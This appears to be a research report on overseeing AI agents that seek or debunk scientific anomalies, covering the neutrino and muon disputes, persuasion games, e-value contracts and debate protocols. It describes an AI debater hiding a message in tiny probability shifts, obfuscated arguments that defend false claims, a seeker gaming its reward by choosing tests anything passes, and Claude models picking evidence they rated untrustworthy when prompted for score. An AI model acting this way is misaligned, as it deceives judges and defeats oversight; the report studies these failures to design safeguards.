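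OPERA's claim that neutrinos had travelled faster than light contradicted relativity and fitted badly with observations of a supernova in 1987. The supernova's neutrinos travelled for some 160,000 years and reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had much lower energies than OPERA's neutrinos, so even this objection needed the auxiliary assumption that a neutrino's speed hardly depends on its energy.

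One suspected ordinary cause was the beam. CERN had been producing the neutrinos with proton pulses about 10 microseconds long, so OPERA could not tell when any single neutrino had left and had to compare the shapes of whole pulses. In October and November 2011 CERN switched to pulses of about 3 nanoseconds. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from these pulses, which arrived 62 nanoseconds early on average. The anomaly had persisted in a new measurement that controlled for a proposed cause, so the seeker would have collected its 10 points under the payoffs described earlier.

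In February 2012 OPERA reported that a loose optical fibre between a GPS receiver and the detector's main clock had delayed the timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the neutrinos look early. A fault in the clock itself partly offset this error. In March the ICARUS collaboration, which had a detector in the same underground laboratory, reported that seven neutrinos from the same short pulses had travelled at the speed of light within the margin of error. CERN sent more short pulses in May. By June, ICARUS, two other Gran Sasso detectors and the repaired OPERA had all measured speeds consistent with the speed of light.

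OPERA's repeat in late 2011 was a good experiment, but it tested the wrong assumption. The timing of all OPERA's neutrinos, both the original 16,000 and the 20 timed more precisely in the repeat, depended on the same loose fibre. Seven neutrinos in a different detector were better evidence because their timing did not depend on that fibre.

### A sound measurement and a moving prediction

The dispute over the muon has lasted much longer, and nobody has found an equipment fault that explains it. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and its magnetic strength differs by about 0.1% from the simple value given by early quantum theory. Short-lived particles that surround the muon cause this difference. Physicists can calculate its size from the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, and unknown particles would change it.

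Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured a larger anomalous magnetic moment for the muon than the theory predicted. A large group of theorists agreed on a prediction in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2020), which describes a disagreement of three to four standard deviations that had lasted well over ten years. Fermilab reused Brookhaven's storage ring, the large magnet in which the muons circulate, with new detectors and a cleaner beam. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues write in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) that the original aim was a "conclusive statement" on whether the disagreement pointed to new physics.

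Fermilab's first result, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. Together the two measurements raised the disagreement to 4.2, as Girotti (2022) reports in *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment*. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 40,000 tries. Fermilab's final result followed in 2025, from more than 300 billion recorded muon decays, and it confirmed the earlier measurements with over four times Brookhaven's precision. By then the theorists had changed their prediction:

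| | Difference from the simple value (× 10⁻¹¹) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Measured average, 2021 | 116,592,061 | 41 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measured average, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

Between 2021 and 2025 the measured average rose by about 10 units. The prediction rose by 223, and the remaining gap of 38 is smaller than its uncertainty of 63. The final measurement differs from the 2020 prediction by nearly six standard deviations, which particle physicists would normally call a discovery.

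The change came from one term in the calculation, the contribution of quarks. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) explains that the 2020 prediction took this term from measurements of electrons colliding with positrons. A newer collision experiment, CMD-3, then disagreed with an older one by more than five standard deviations, and the theorists decided that averaging such results would mean little. For the 2025 prediction, they instead used computer simulations of the force between quarks. Nobody yet knows why the collision experiments disagree, but Hertzog and Hoferichter expect theorists to use the collision data again once someone finds the reason.

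The Fermilab experiment was sound but did not decide the dispute. The auxiliary assumption in doubt was part of the theoretical prediction, so measuring more muons could not test it. The measurement is now about four times as precise as the theory, and Aguillard and colleagues write that a firm comparison has to wait until the simulations and the collision data agree. A seeker rewarded for every excess that survives a new measurement would have received its reward in 2021 and kept it, although the excess may turn out to be an error in the calculation.

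Even a sound experiment needs a lot of interpretation. For the final three years of data, the Fermilab team corrected its raw result by 572 parts per billion, about four times the uncertainty that remained. One correction was for metal plates that vibrated whenever the machine charged them, which Hertzog and Hoferichter say nobody had expected. While preparing the final result, the team also found three mistakes or gaps in its earlier analyses, including a wrong sign. Correcting them moved the results from 2019 and 2020 by a total of 98 parts per billion, less than half of the uncertainty on those results, so the conclusion held.

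An independent check is still to come. Fermilab reused Brookhaven's ring magnet, although Aguillard and colleagues treat the two experiments' systematic errors as unrelated because the beam and detectors changed so much. A planned experiment at J-PARC in Japan will use slower muons and a much smaller magnet. Its original precision goal, about 450 parts per billion, is well short of Fermilab's, but an error caused by the shared ring would probably not affect its result.

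### Experiments and people as oracles

A laboratory can often measure an instrument's errors, for example by pointing a detector at a lamp of known brightness and checking how far off the reading is. This is an advantage over human judges that isn't in the theorems. In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could find the error rate ε for people on questions where human judgement is the only source of answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could give some idea of it. Calibration is also limited because the lamp tests the detector only under conditions that people already understand, and an anomaly may lie outside them.

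The table compares a person with a single follow-up apparatus on the conditions that matter for debate's guarantees.

| Condition on the oracle | Person | Experiment | Which meets it better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments do not sway its answers | Rhetoric and flattery can work | Readings ignore arguments | Experiment |
| The same question keeps the same odds of each answer | Fatigue and wording change answers | Steady if the laboratory controls the conditions | Experiment |
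| Somebody can measure its errors | Difficult where people are the only standard | Reference samples help, within their range | Experiment |
| Repeated answers err independently | Different people share some biases | Runs share one calibration and one design | Person, if the laboratory has only one apparatus |
| Honest debaters can predict its answers | Often, from human writing | Poorly, for a measurement nobody has made | Person |
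| It can answer whatever question the debate reaches | Almost anything expressible in words | Only what the apparatus can measure | Person |
| Many answers are affordable | Minutes of work for each | Seconds to years for each | Usually a person |
| Its answer settles the question in dispute | Yes, where human judgement is the standard | Only together with the auxiliary assumptions | Person, on questions of judgement |

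## Who chooses the follow-up experiment

Arguments can't change an instrument's reading, but somebody has to decide what to measure, and whoever decides may have a stake in the result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses the investigation but must report its outcome honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, exactly half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts 60%, despite reasoning perfectly and knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

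A seeker that chooses its own follow-up is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose 30% of its claims are genuine anomalies. The table compares a fair test, the prosecutor's design, and a test that a debunker might prefer, which is so insensitive that even a genuine anomaly rarely passes.

| Test | Genuine anomalies that pass | Other claims that pass | All claims that pass | Genuine share of passes | Genuine share of failures |
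|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90% | 5% | 30.5% | 89% | 4% |
| Seeker's choice | 100% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Debunker's choice | 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 81% | 28% |

If the seeker gains 10 points for a pass and loses 1 for a failure, it averages 5.6 points per claim with its own test and 2.4 with the fair one. The laboratory is also easier to exploit than the judge. The judge would stop convicting if the prosecutor's investigation incriminated any more innocent people, but the seeker gets 10 points for a pass on any test. The seeker's best choice is therefore a test that every claim passes, such as measuring channel 412 again while the electronics warm up as before.

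Interested parties do commission tests. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a review of randomised drug trials, found six that drug companies had supported. Five favoured the supporting company's drug and the sixth found no difference. Six trials are too few to show why, but a company can get such a record without tampering with data, just by paying for comparisons it expects to win.

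### Four ways to choose

The laboratory could let the seeker or the debunker choose the follow-up experiment, appoint a neutral planner to choose it, or require both agents to commit to predictions before anyone runs it.

The debunker is a natural choice to pick the follow-up experiment because it knows which ordinary cause it wants to control for. But it could earn nearly the full reward by picking a test too insensitive to detect the claimed excess and confidently predicting that the excess won't appear. The laboratory can block this by adding an artificial excess of the claimed size and checking that the test detects it. Even with this check, if a genuine new effect depends on temperature, the debunker could ask for a temperature at which the effect disappears and then attribute the original result to drift.

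Each side could also commission its own experiment. Ravindran and Cui (2020) prove in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that the truth then comes out in every equilibrium, provided there are two possible truths and the parties have opposed interests and care about the outcome at all. Any doubt that helps one party hurts the other, which then has a reason to remove it and can always do so by commissioning a decisive experiment.

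The theorem assumes that each side can run any experiment, and that their results are independent once the truth is fixed. If the sides have only a few experiments to choose from, competition can leave the judge with less information than before. A version of the theorem survives if each side has only one kind of experiment but can repeat it without limit. But in a laboratory, repeated runs on one detector share its faults. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) also finds that full disclosure depends on the receiver's prior beliefs.

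A neutral planner has no reward at stake, but it needs information and a goal. Most of its information will come from the seeker and the debunker, so persuasion, which the instrument was supposed to eliminate, can affect which measurement it chooses. Its goal can also cause problems, even if nobody tries to influence the planner.

### Twelve summaries of the same data

Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, held the data and the judge fixed and let an agent choose only which summary of the data the judge received. The data came from simulated physical systems, such as a substance that drifts and spreads in a moving fluid. The judge was a computer program, called the verifier, designed to identify which equation produced the data. It has a library of eight possible terms, which it can combine in 92 ways. It either identifies an equation, reports that the library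 lacks a necessary term, or returns no verdict. Reporting a missing term amounts to reporting an anomaly, because the known physics does not fit the data.

The verifier works from integrals of the data over time, each weighted by an oscillating function. The agent was allowed to choose any of twelve summaries, which combined 7, 13 or 25 time samples with two, three, four or five weighting functions. But seven samples are too few to follow the fastest function when five are used, so the integrals are wrong. The verifier then wrongly counts this numerical error as missing physics.

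A public score gave 10 points for a definite verdict, plus up to 1 point for a clear identification or up to 4 points for rejecting the library with a large mismatch. In one example, the library contained the true equation. The summary with 25 samples and two functions led the verifier to identify it and scored 10.87, but the summary with seven samples and five functions led it to reject the library and scored 13.77.

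Oikonomou and Raonic then ran 1,800 simulated cases, always choosing the summary with the highest score. The library contained the true equation in 1,500 of them, and the verifier wrongly rejected it every time. The verifier was right in the other 300, where a term was missing. The planner was a simple rule that gained nothing from either verdict, but its score rewarded a dramatic rejection more than a correct identification, which was enough to cause the errors. When Oikonomou and Raonic later tried other settings for the score, the best ones reduced the errors to 13 in 180.

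They also asked three Claude models, which could see the verdicts and scores, to choose a summary from the same twelve. The table shows how many wrong verdicts followed in 180 cases where the library was complete.

| What the prompt asked for | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| A decisive verdict | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| The highest score | 174 | 144 | 102 |
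| Missing physics | 179 | 180 | 180 |

When the models were asked to look for missing physics, every follow-up experiment they chose produced a false anomaly (one Opus request timed out). An anomaly-seeker has the same goal, and training would presumably reinforce it.

In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models which summary they trusted least. Opus named the one with seven samples and five functions in 188 of 216 cases. In those 188 cases, it chose that same summary 175 times when asked to report missing physics and twice when asked to be accurate. Because the answers come from separate calls, they don't show what the model considered when it chose, but they suggest that being able to recognise bad evidence won't stop a model from using it.

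One safeguard is to leave a case undecided unless, for a given number of time samples, the verifier reaches the same definite verdict with two, three, four and five functions. Under this rule, only 3 of the 1,800 verdicts were wrong and 362 cases (20%) stayed undecided, compared with 41 wrong and 317 undecided when the verifier always used 25 samples and five functions.

The fixed choice did better on another set of 900 simulated cases involving two reacting chemicals. It was right every time, while the agreement rule made no errors but left 255 cases undecided. Choosing the highest score gave 72 wrong verdicts. In 69 of these, the verifier accepted an equation that left out diffusion, which is the mistake a debunker would want. All 69 came from summaries with 25 samples and two functions, the combination that gave the right answer in the earlier example.

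The evidence for these results is narrow, because all the data are simulated, the models come from one company, and each model had to pick one of twelve ready-made summaries in a single turn. The noise in the main experiments was at most 0.5%, and in a control with 1% noise, 20% of the verdicts were wrong. Agreement also can't correct a verifier that is wrong from every angle. In a stress test on harder systems, the agreement rule gave 6,761 wrong verdicts and no right ones in 11,000 cases where the library was complete.

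Agreement between separately built tests is better evidence, if the tests really are separate. In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a system that designs RNA molecules to fold into knotted shapes. Its designs for 43 of 60 target shapes passed the folding predictor it had used to design them, but only one design passed all three predictors in the audit. Even those three predictors share assumptions about the energy of folding, so they could all make the same mistake.

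### When the data don't contain the answer

In the simulations, a better summary corrected most of the errors because the stored data contained the answer. In the vitamin D demonstration by Fa and Culjak, two agents with opposite instructions analysed the same health survey, which may not contain the answer.

Agent A, which had to find a link, estimated that depression scores fall by 0.045 points, on a scale from 0 to 27, for every additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.068 to a fall of 0.023. Agent B, which had to find no link, reported its estimate per nanomole. Converted to agent A's units, that estimate is a rise of 0.005 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060. This interval includes agent A's estimate.

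Much of what the agents did followed from their prompts. Agent A's prompt told it to use the survey's statistical weights and to adjust for income, education, body mass and other factors. Agent B's prompt told it to ignore the survey design and to adjust for little more than age and sex. Both prompts asked for one further defensible analysis if the result pointed the wrong way. The demonstration therefore shows how easily an interested party can get a respectable analysis with the result it wants, but it is weaker evidence of what agents do without such instructions.

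A referee might well prefer the analysis with survey weights, but even a perfect analysis would not show why low vitamin D and depression are correlated. Low vitamin D might worsen people's mood, or depressed people might spend less time outdoors and so get less of the sunlight that produces vitamin D. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, because both would produce the same correlation and it measured each person only once. Fa and Culjak point out that causal conclusions depend on assumptions about how the data came about, and that we cannot test those assumptions with the same correlations. A trial that gives vitamin D to randomly chosen people can test them, because mood should improve only if the first explanation is right.

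Reanalysis can still expose a coding mistake or a result that depends on one arbitrary choice, and a debunker should look for both.

### Predictions before the measurement

A new measurement does little to settle a dispute if both sides can explain any result afterwards. Suppose the seeker and the debunker must state beforehand how likely the excess in channel 412 is to persist at a steady temperature. The seeker says 95% and the debunker says 5%. The laboratory then takes the measurement and divides the probability the seeker gave to the actual result by the probability the debunker gave to it. The ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19 if the excess persists, and 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, if it disappears.

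If the debunker's forecast is correct, the average ratio is

$$0.05 \times \frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.95 \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = 1$$

This makes the ratio an e-value. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from data, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a payout of $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average payout would exceed $1.

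The laboratory can multiply e-values from successive tests, provided that each one averages at most 1 given everything that came before. It can then stop whenever the product reaches 20, and its risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. If there is nothing to find, a laboratory that repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate until it gets a positive result has a 64% chance of getting one within 20 attempts.

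Huang and colleagues built POPPER on this principle. It converts each test's p-value p, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the effect is absent, into an e-value. One valid conversion is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The threshold for a 5% error rate is an e-value of 20. A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, so two such tests exceed the threshold with a product of 25. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach it. A completely unsuccessful test, with p = 1, gives an e-value of 0.5 and so halves the product.

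In one published run, POPPER examined whether a gene called ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling molecule in the immune system. The first test gave p = 1 and reduced the total to 0.5. A test of gene activity across tissues gave p = 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. Another attempt produced no p-value, and a test of rare genetic variants then gave p = 0.00047. The total ended at 30.78, well above the threshold of 10 that Huang and colleagues used for a 10% error rate. (The published total is consistent with the failed attempt counting as another factor of one half.)

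They measured how often POPPER confirmed false and true hypotheses on three sets of problems:

| Problems | False hypotheses confirmed | The same, without a relevance check | True hypotheses confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings in six fields | 10.3% | 13.4% | 63.8% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 59.1% |

The relevance check is a language model that discards tests whose outcome doesn't bear on the hypothesis. Without it, the system confirmed about a third of the false gene hypotheses. The design agent had no stake in the result, but it sometimes picked tests that a false hypothesis could pass, and e-values don't correct for that.

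POPPER makes its agents commit to a test before they see the data by showing them only the names and descriptions of the columns. To measure its error rates, the researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of stored data. But shuffling destroys every association between columns, including those caused by contamination or bad calibration, so the measured error rates cover only false positives due to chance, not those with other ordinary causes. If a warm detector gives p = 0.01 on every repeat, three repeats bring the total to 125, which looks like overwhelming evidence for an anomaly that doesn't exist.

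The p-values must also be correct. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a study of AI agents that test hypotheses, opens with a case where GPT-5.4 detected outliers in the data but still fitted a straight line and reported a false discovery. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure in POPPER, accounting for 36% of the errors that Huang and colleagues analysed.

### Paying the seeker by e-value

E-values can also set the seeker's reward. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider a company that pays a fee to run a drug trial, may stop the trial at any time, and earns a reward that depends on the data. They prove that a company with an ineffective drug cannot profit on average if the reward, divided by the fee, is an e-value at every possible stopping point. When the reward comes only at the end, no other kind of contract gives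 this guarantee.

A laboratory could deduct 1 point when the seeker files a claim, then award 5 points when the accumulated evidence first reaches 10 and another 10 points when it reaches 20. If there is nothing to find, the evidence reaches 10 at most one time in ten and 20 at most one time in twenty. The average award is then at most 5/10 + 10/20 = 1 point, which only offsets the deduction. The seeker can't raise the average above 1 point by repeating the measurement until it gets lucky. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) goes further and lets the company design each new trial, including its size and participants, while e-values keep the test valid.

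Under such a contract, the laboratory could let the seeker choose the experiment, as long as "nothing to find" covers ordinary causes as well as chance. The debunker would name those causes before the measurement. If it names drift, the e-value must average at most 1 under drift too. Suppose the seeker then proposes to repeat the measurement without controlling the temperature. A genuine anomaly and drift would each produce an excess 95% of the time, so the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and the seeker earns nothing if the excess appears again. To earn something, it has to propose a test that distinguishes the two. It could still profit from ordinary causes that nobody has named.

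Even when both sides commit to numerical forecasts, a debunker that expects to lose could avoid a test by copying the seeker's forecast. If the laboratory measures where the two forecasts differ most, no measurement would then seem worthwhile. The laboratory could discourage this by making some measurements at random and scoring the forecasts on those.

### Steering with accurate statements

Even if every claim is true and every test is fair, the seeker still chooses which claims to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom in debate. In its example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, which it is. A debater can win by choosing evidence that proves this and also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge wasn't asked about maintenance, so the protocol doesn't check what the judge comes to believe about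 it.

They prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate with a noisy oracle. Bob can successfully challenge only errors large enough for the verifier to detect, so Alice can signal a hidden fact by slightly raising every probability she states if the fact is true and slightly lowering it if the fact is false. Her chance of winning hardly changes if the shift is below 1/(16d), where d is the precision setting from the protocol. With d = 150, the limit is about 0.04 percentage points. The information she conveys grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, so after enough steps the judge could work out the hidden fact. At such small shifts this would take millions of steps, so the theorem matters mostly for very long debates.

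A simpler example in the same paper is closer to the seeker's situation. A program must find any marked entry in a long list. Three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, and the hidden fact is which half. If the program checks entries at random, it always returns a correct answer, but the answer comes from that half three times out of four, so it is a clue to the hidden fact. A program that deliberately searches one half more often can send a message of its choice while still giving only correct answers.

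Now suppose that 40 of the detector's channels have genuine excesses, 20 in the upper half of the detector and 20 in the lower half, and the laboratory has time for ten follow-ups. The seeker reports ten channels, all from the upper half. Every report is accurate, so the debunker has nothing to refute, every excess survives, and the seeker collects its full reward. The laboratory would probably conclude that the source lies above the detector, because ten channels drawn at random from the 40 would all come from the upper half only about once in 4,600 draws.

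If the laboratory could follow up every claim, the seeker would lose 10 points for each anomaly it omitted. With only ten follow-ups available, it loses no points by choosing which anomalies to report. The laboratory could ask for the full list and pick ten channels at random, but the seeker may have left channels off the list or never searched the lower half.

To find patterns across many statements, Holland and colleagues propose a modified debate in which Bob may also challenge the average of Alice's errors over a run of recent steps. Checking 100 steps together can expose a persistent shift about ten times smaller than checking one step can, but the verifier has to do more work. They prove that this defeats the strategy of shifting every probability the same way, but don't claim that it stops other kinds of selection. A comparable check for the detector would be to measure a few randomly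 chosen channels that the seeker didn't report. If the lower half had as many excesses as the upper half, the laboratory would know that the pattern came from the seeker's selection.

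## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A seeker that picks among true anomalies leaves a pattern that random checks can expose. It is harder to deal with an obfuscated argument, in which both agents know there is a flaw but neither can find it. In most versions of debate, the honest side wins by pointing to the faulty step, which it can't do here.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran into the problem while testing debate with people. Their debaters argued over physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. Each judge had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question, so the judges needed the debaters' help.

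At first the dishonest debaters used cruder tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. To stop debaters from dodging questions, they made them commit to definite claims. They also replaced win-or-lose scoring with a proper scoring rule, because the old scoring rewarded overconfidence. If the right probability for a statement is 98% and a liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better 98% of the time.

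One tactic still worked after all the repairs. The dishonest debater built a long argument from steps that an honest expert might well have used, and only a few of the steps were false. The honest debater knew enough physics to be sure that the conclusion was wrong, but didn't know which step to attack. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

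The liar doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false: "A implies F" if A is true, and "A" if it isn't. The liar then splits each statement in two using a new claim. For example, the liar can replace "A" with "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A", which together imply A. If A is false, exactly one of those two is false. The false statement is equally likely to be any of the resulting four. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 statements, and an opponent who attacks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

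An honest argument can look much like one with a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and less than half of each came to about 30 statements. An error in almost any of those statements could have undermined the conclusion. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. A dishonest debater can also attack an honest argument by insisting that it has a flaw somewhere. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument in which one debater says a flaw is likely, the other disagrees, and nearly every step that anyone checks is right.

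### A number with hidden factors

In the standard example, a computer can quickly show that a number is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller whole numbers, without finding those numbers. If the number is the product of two very large primes, nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them.

Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into 1,000 intervals and says that none of them contains a prime factor. Bob runs the test and learns that the number is composite, so one or two of her 1,000 statements are false, because the number has only two prime factors. If Bob picks a statement at random, he has at most a 1 in 500 chance of picking a false one. Even if he succeeds, Alice divides that interval into 1,000 smaller ones and he has to guess again. Alice can make this argument with almost no effort and without knowing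 where the factors are.

Bob could show the judge his test result instead. The judge would then have to trust the test, and Alice could reply that the proof behind it has a mistake she can't locate. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of an enormous number. They saw no such difference in the physics debates.

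*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way for Bob to expose Alice's ignorance. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate which intervals contain factors of the product. If the copy can't answer, Alice's confident statements about the original number are worth little. This method requires Bob to make problems that he can answer but that Alice can't tell from the real ones, which isn't always possible. For the proof-of-work puzzles behind some cryptocurrencies, for instance, even producing one puzzle together with its solution is hard.

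### Betting on the direction of an error

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, which may be far too long. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, gives only the parts that come up, and nobody has to find the flaw. In earlier protocols Bob picked the sub-claim to attack, but here, as the estimator, he only states probabilities for the sub-claims, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

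Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix two numbers in advance: d, the number of times Alice may break a claim into parts, and ρ, which limits how delicate her argument may be. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes, and a random draw gives "yes" with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.
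2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too low or too high, or calls it about right and makes no bet. She also breaks the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob forecasts all the sub-claims together, giving a probability to every combination of true and false.
4. Another random draw picks one combination from Bob's forecast. The outcome is 1 if that combination would make the main claim true, and 0 otherwise. Alice wins the gap between this outcome and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she bet on, and loses it if not.
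5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 with the probability Bob gave it. The stakes are ρ times higher than before.
6. When they reach the bottom, the oracle answers the last sub-claim, and its answer settles the last bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise to protect an honest Alice. If Bob misstates a probability, he must either keep misstating probabilities until the oracle's answer contradicts him, or switch to the truth at some level and contradict himself. By then the stakes are high enough for Alice to recover her earlier losses.

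Suppose Alice claims that none of 20 possible causes explains the excess in channel 412. One of them does, but neither side knows which. Bob gives her claim no chance of being true. When she lists the 20 sub-claims, he forecasts that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 95% chance of being true. His forecasts are consistent with each other, and Alice gains nothing in step 4. She picks a sub-claim and bets that 95% is too low. She gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, which averages zero, and so does the opposite bet. Bob has stopped her from profiting without finding the cause, whereas a debunker has to name one.

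### The theorem and its condition

The guarantee for an honest Alice is that she earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, provided that she knows the right answer to every sub-claim that can come up and that her argument is stable enough. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice is that for any strategy she uses, some Bob can keep her average low:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Alice's reward}] \le \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

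This average is over a range of questions, and Bob can shrink the margin η by doing more work. If η is small enough, Alice can't earn the honest reward unless she answers nearly every question correctly.

Bob's work grows in proportion to q·2³ᵠ·d²/η². The exponential factor appears because q sub-claims have 2ᵠ combinations of true and false, and Bob has to forecast them all. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run that procedure, so developers would have to find Bob by training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

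Stability measures how far doubts about the sub-claims can spread to the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, however the errors in its sub-claims are correlated,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho \cdot \max_i \Pr[\text{sub-claim } i \text{ changes}]$$

In the paper's example, two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 1 divided by 1/4, or 4. ρ is the same quantity as Li and colleagues' fractional block sensitivity, which was also 4 in their example of published papers.

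In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the paper's main theorem by redefining stability. This report uses the corrected version.

Only the honest Alice needs stability, so instability may make a true claim fail but does not help a false one. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes praised the mathematics but replied that the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same.

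### Twenty ordinary causes

The claim that an anomaly has no ordinary cause is about as delicate as a claim can be. If the laboratory lists q possible causes, the seeker's claim is a conjunction of q sub-claims, each ruling out one cause, and it is false if any one of them is false. As before, applying the theorems to anomalies is an inference, not a published result.

Suppose all q sub-claims are true, and then let each of them fail with probability at most ε. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

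$$\Pr[\text{conclusion fails}] \le \sum_{i=1}^{q} \Pr[\text{sub-claim } i \text{ fails}] \le q\varepsilon$$

So ρ is at most q. It equals q, because if exactly one sub-claim fails and each is equally likely to be the one, each sub-claim fails with probability 1/q while the conclusion fails for certain.

A debunker that has found the true cause is in a much better position. The verdict that drift caused the excess depends only on the sub-claim about drift, so ρ = 1.

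The seeker can list its 20 sub-claims all at once, or split them in two repeatedly, so that every claim has only two parts. Five rounds of splitting make room for 32 sub-claims, and the seeker can fill the 12 spare places with statements that everybody accepts.

| | All 20 at one level | Pairs over five levels |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 20 | 2 |
| Honest prover's guaranteed average reward | 1/20² = 1/400 | 1/2⁶ = 1/64 |
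| Exponential factor in the estimator's work | 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸ | 2⁶ = 64 |

No estimator could do the work for a single list of 20, so the pairs are clearly better. The margin η must also be well below the guaranteed reward. Because the work grows with 1/η², this multiplies it by about 160,000 for the single list and 4,000 for the pairs.

But rearranging the list doesn't save any measurements. The lower bound of Li and colleagues is (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions for a checker that has to be right with probability 1 − δ. For a single list of 20 causes and 95% reliability, that is at least 18 questions, so the laboratory might as well check all 20. The bound applies when the answer about one cause is unrelated to the answers about the others. A laboratory can sometimes do better by moving the electronics to another room with another power supply, which might rule out half a dozen causes at once.

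The laboratory has to set ρ before it sees the argument, and a value that suits most scientific claims will be too low for this one. Suppose it chooses ρ = 4, as for the drug studies, and the seeker lists its 20 causes at one level. The seeker knows that the anomaly is genuine. The estimator can admit that it is, or it can spread doubt exactly as Bob did when there was a hidden cause.

| Case | Seeker's average reward, ρ = 4 | Seeker's average reward, ρ = 20 |
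|---|---|---|
| Genuine anomaly, estimator admits it | 0.0625 | 0.0025 |
| Genuine anomaly, estimator spreads doubt | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One hidden cause, estimator spreads doubt | 0 | 0 |

With ρ = 4, the estimator loses less by doubting a genuine anomaly than by admitting it, so it will call the claim false. A longer list reduces the loss from doubting even further, to only 0.001 with 1,000 causes. With ρ = 20, the estimator loses much less by admitting the anomaly than by doubting it, but the seeker's reward for being right is then only 1/400, in a game where the last bet alone can be worth almost a full point. Training on such a weak signal would be slow.

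Under the blunter protocol of Li and colleagues, an argument that exceeds the sensitivity limit loses immediately, even if everything Alice said was true. They defend this as a natural restriction, since people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on every one of its fuzzy judgements being right. That is good advice for most arguments, but it would make the laboratory suspicious of nearly every anomaly.

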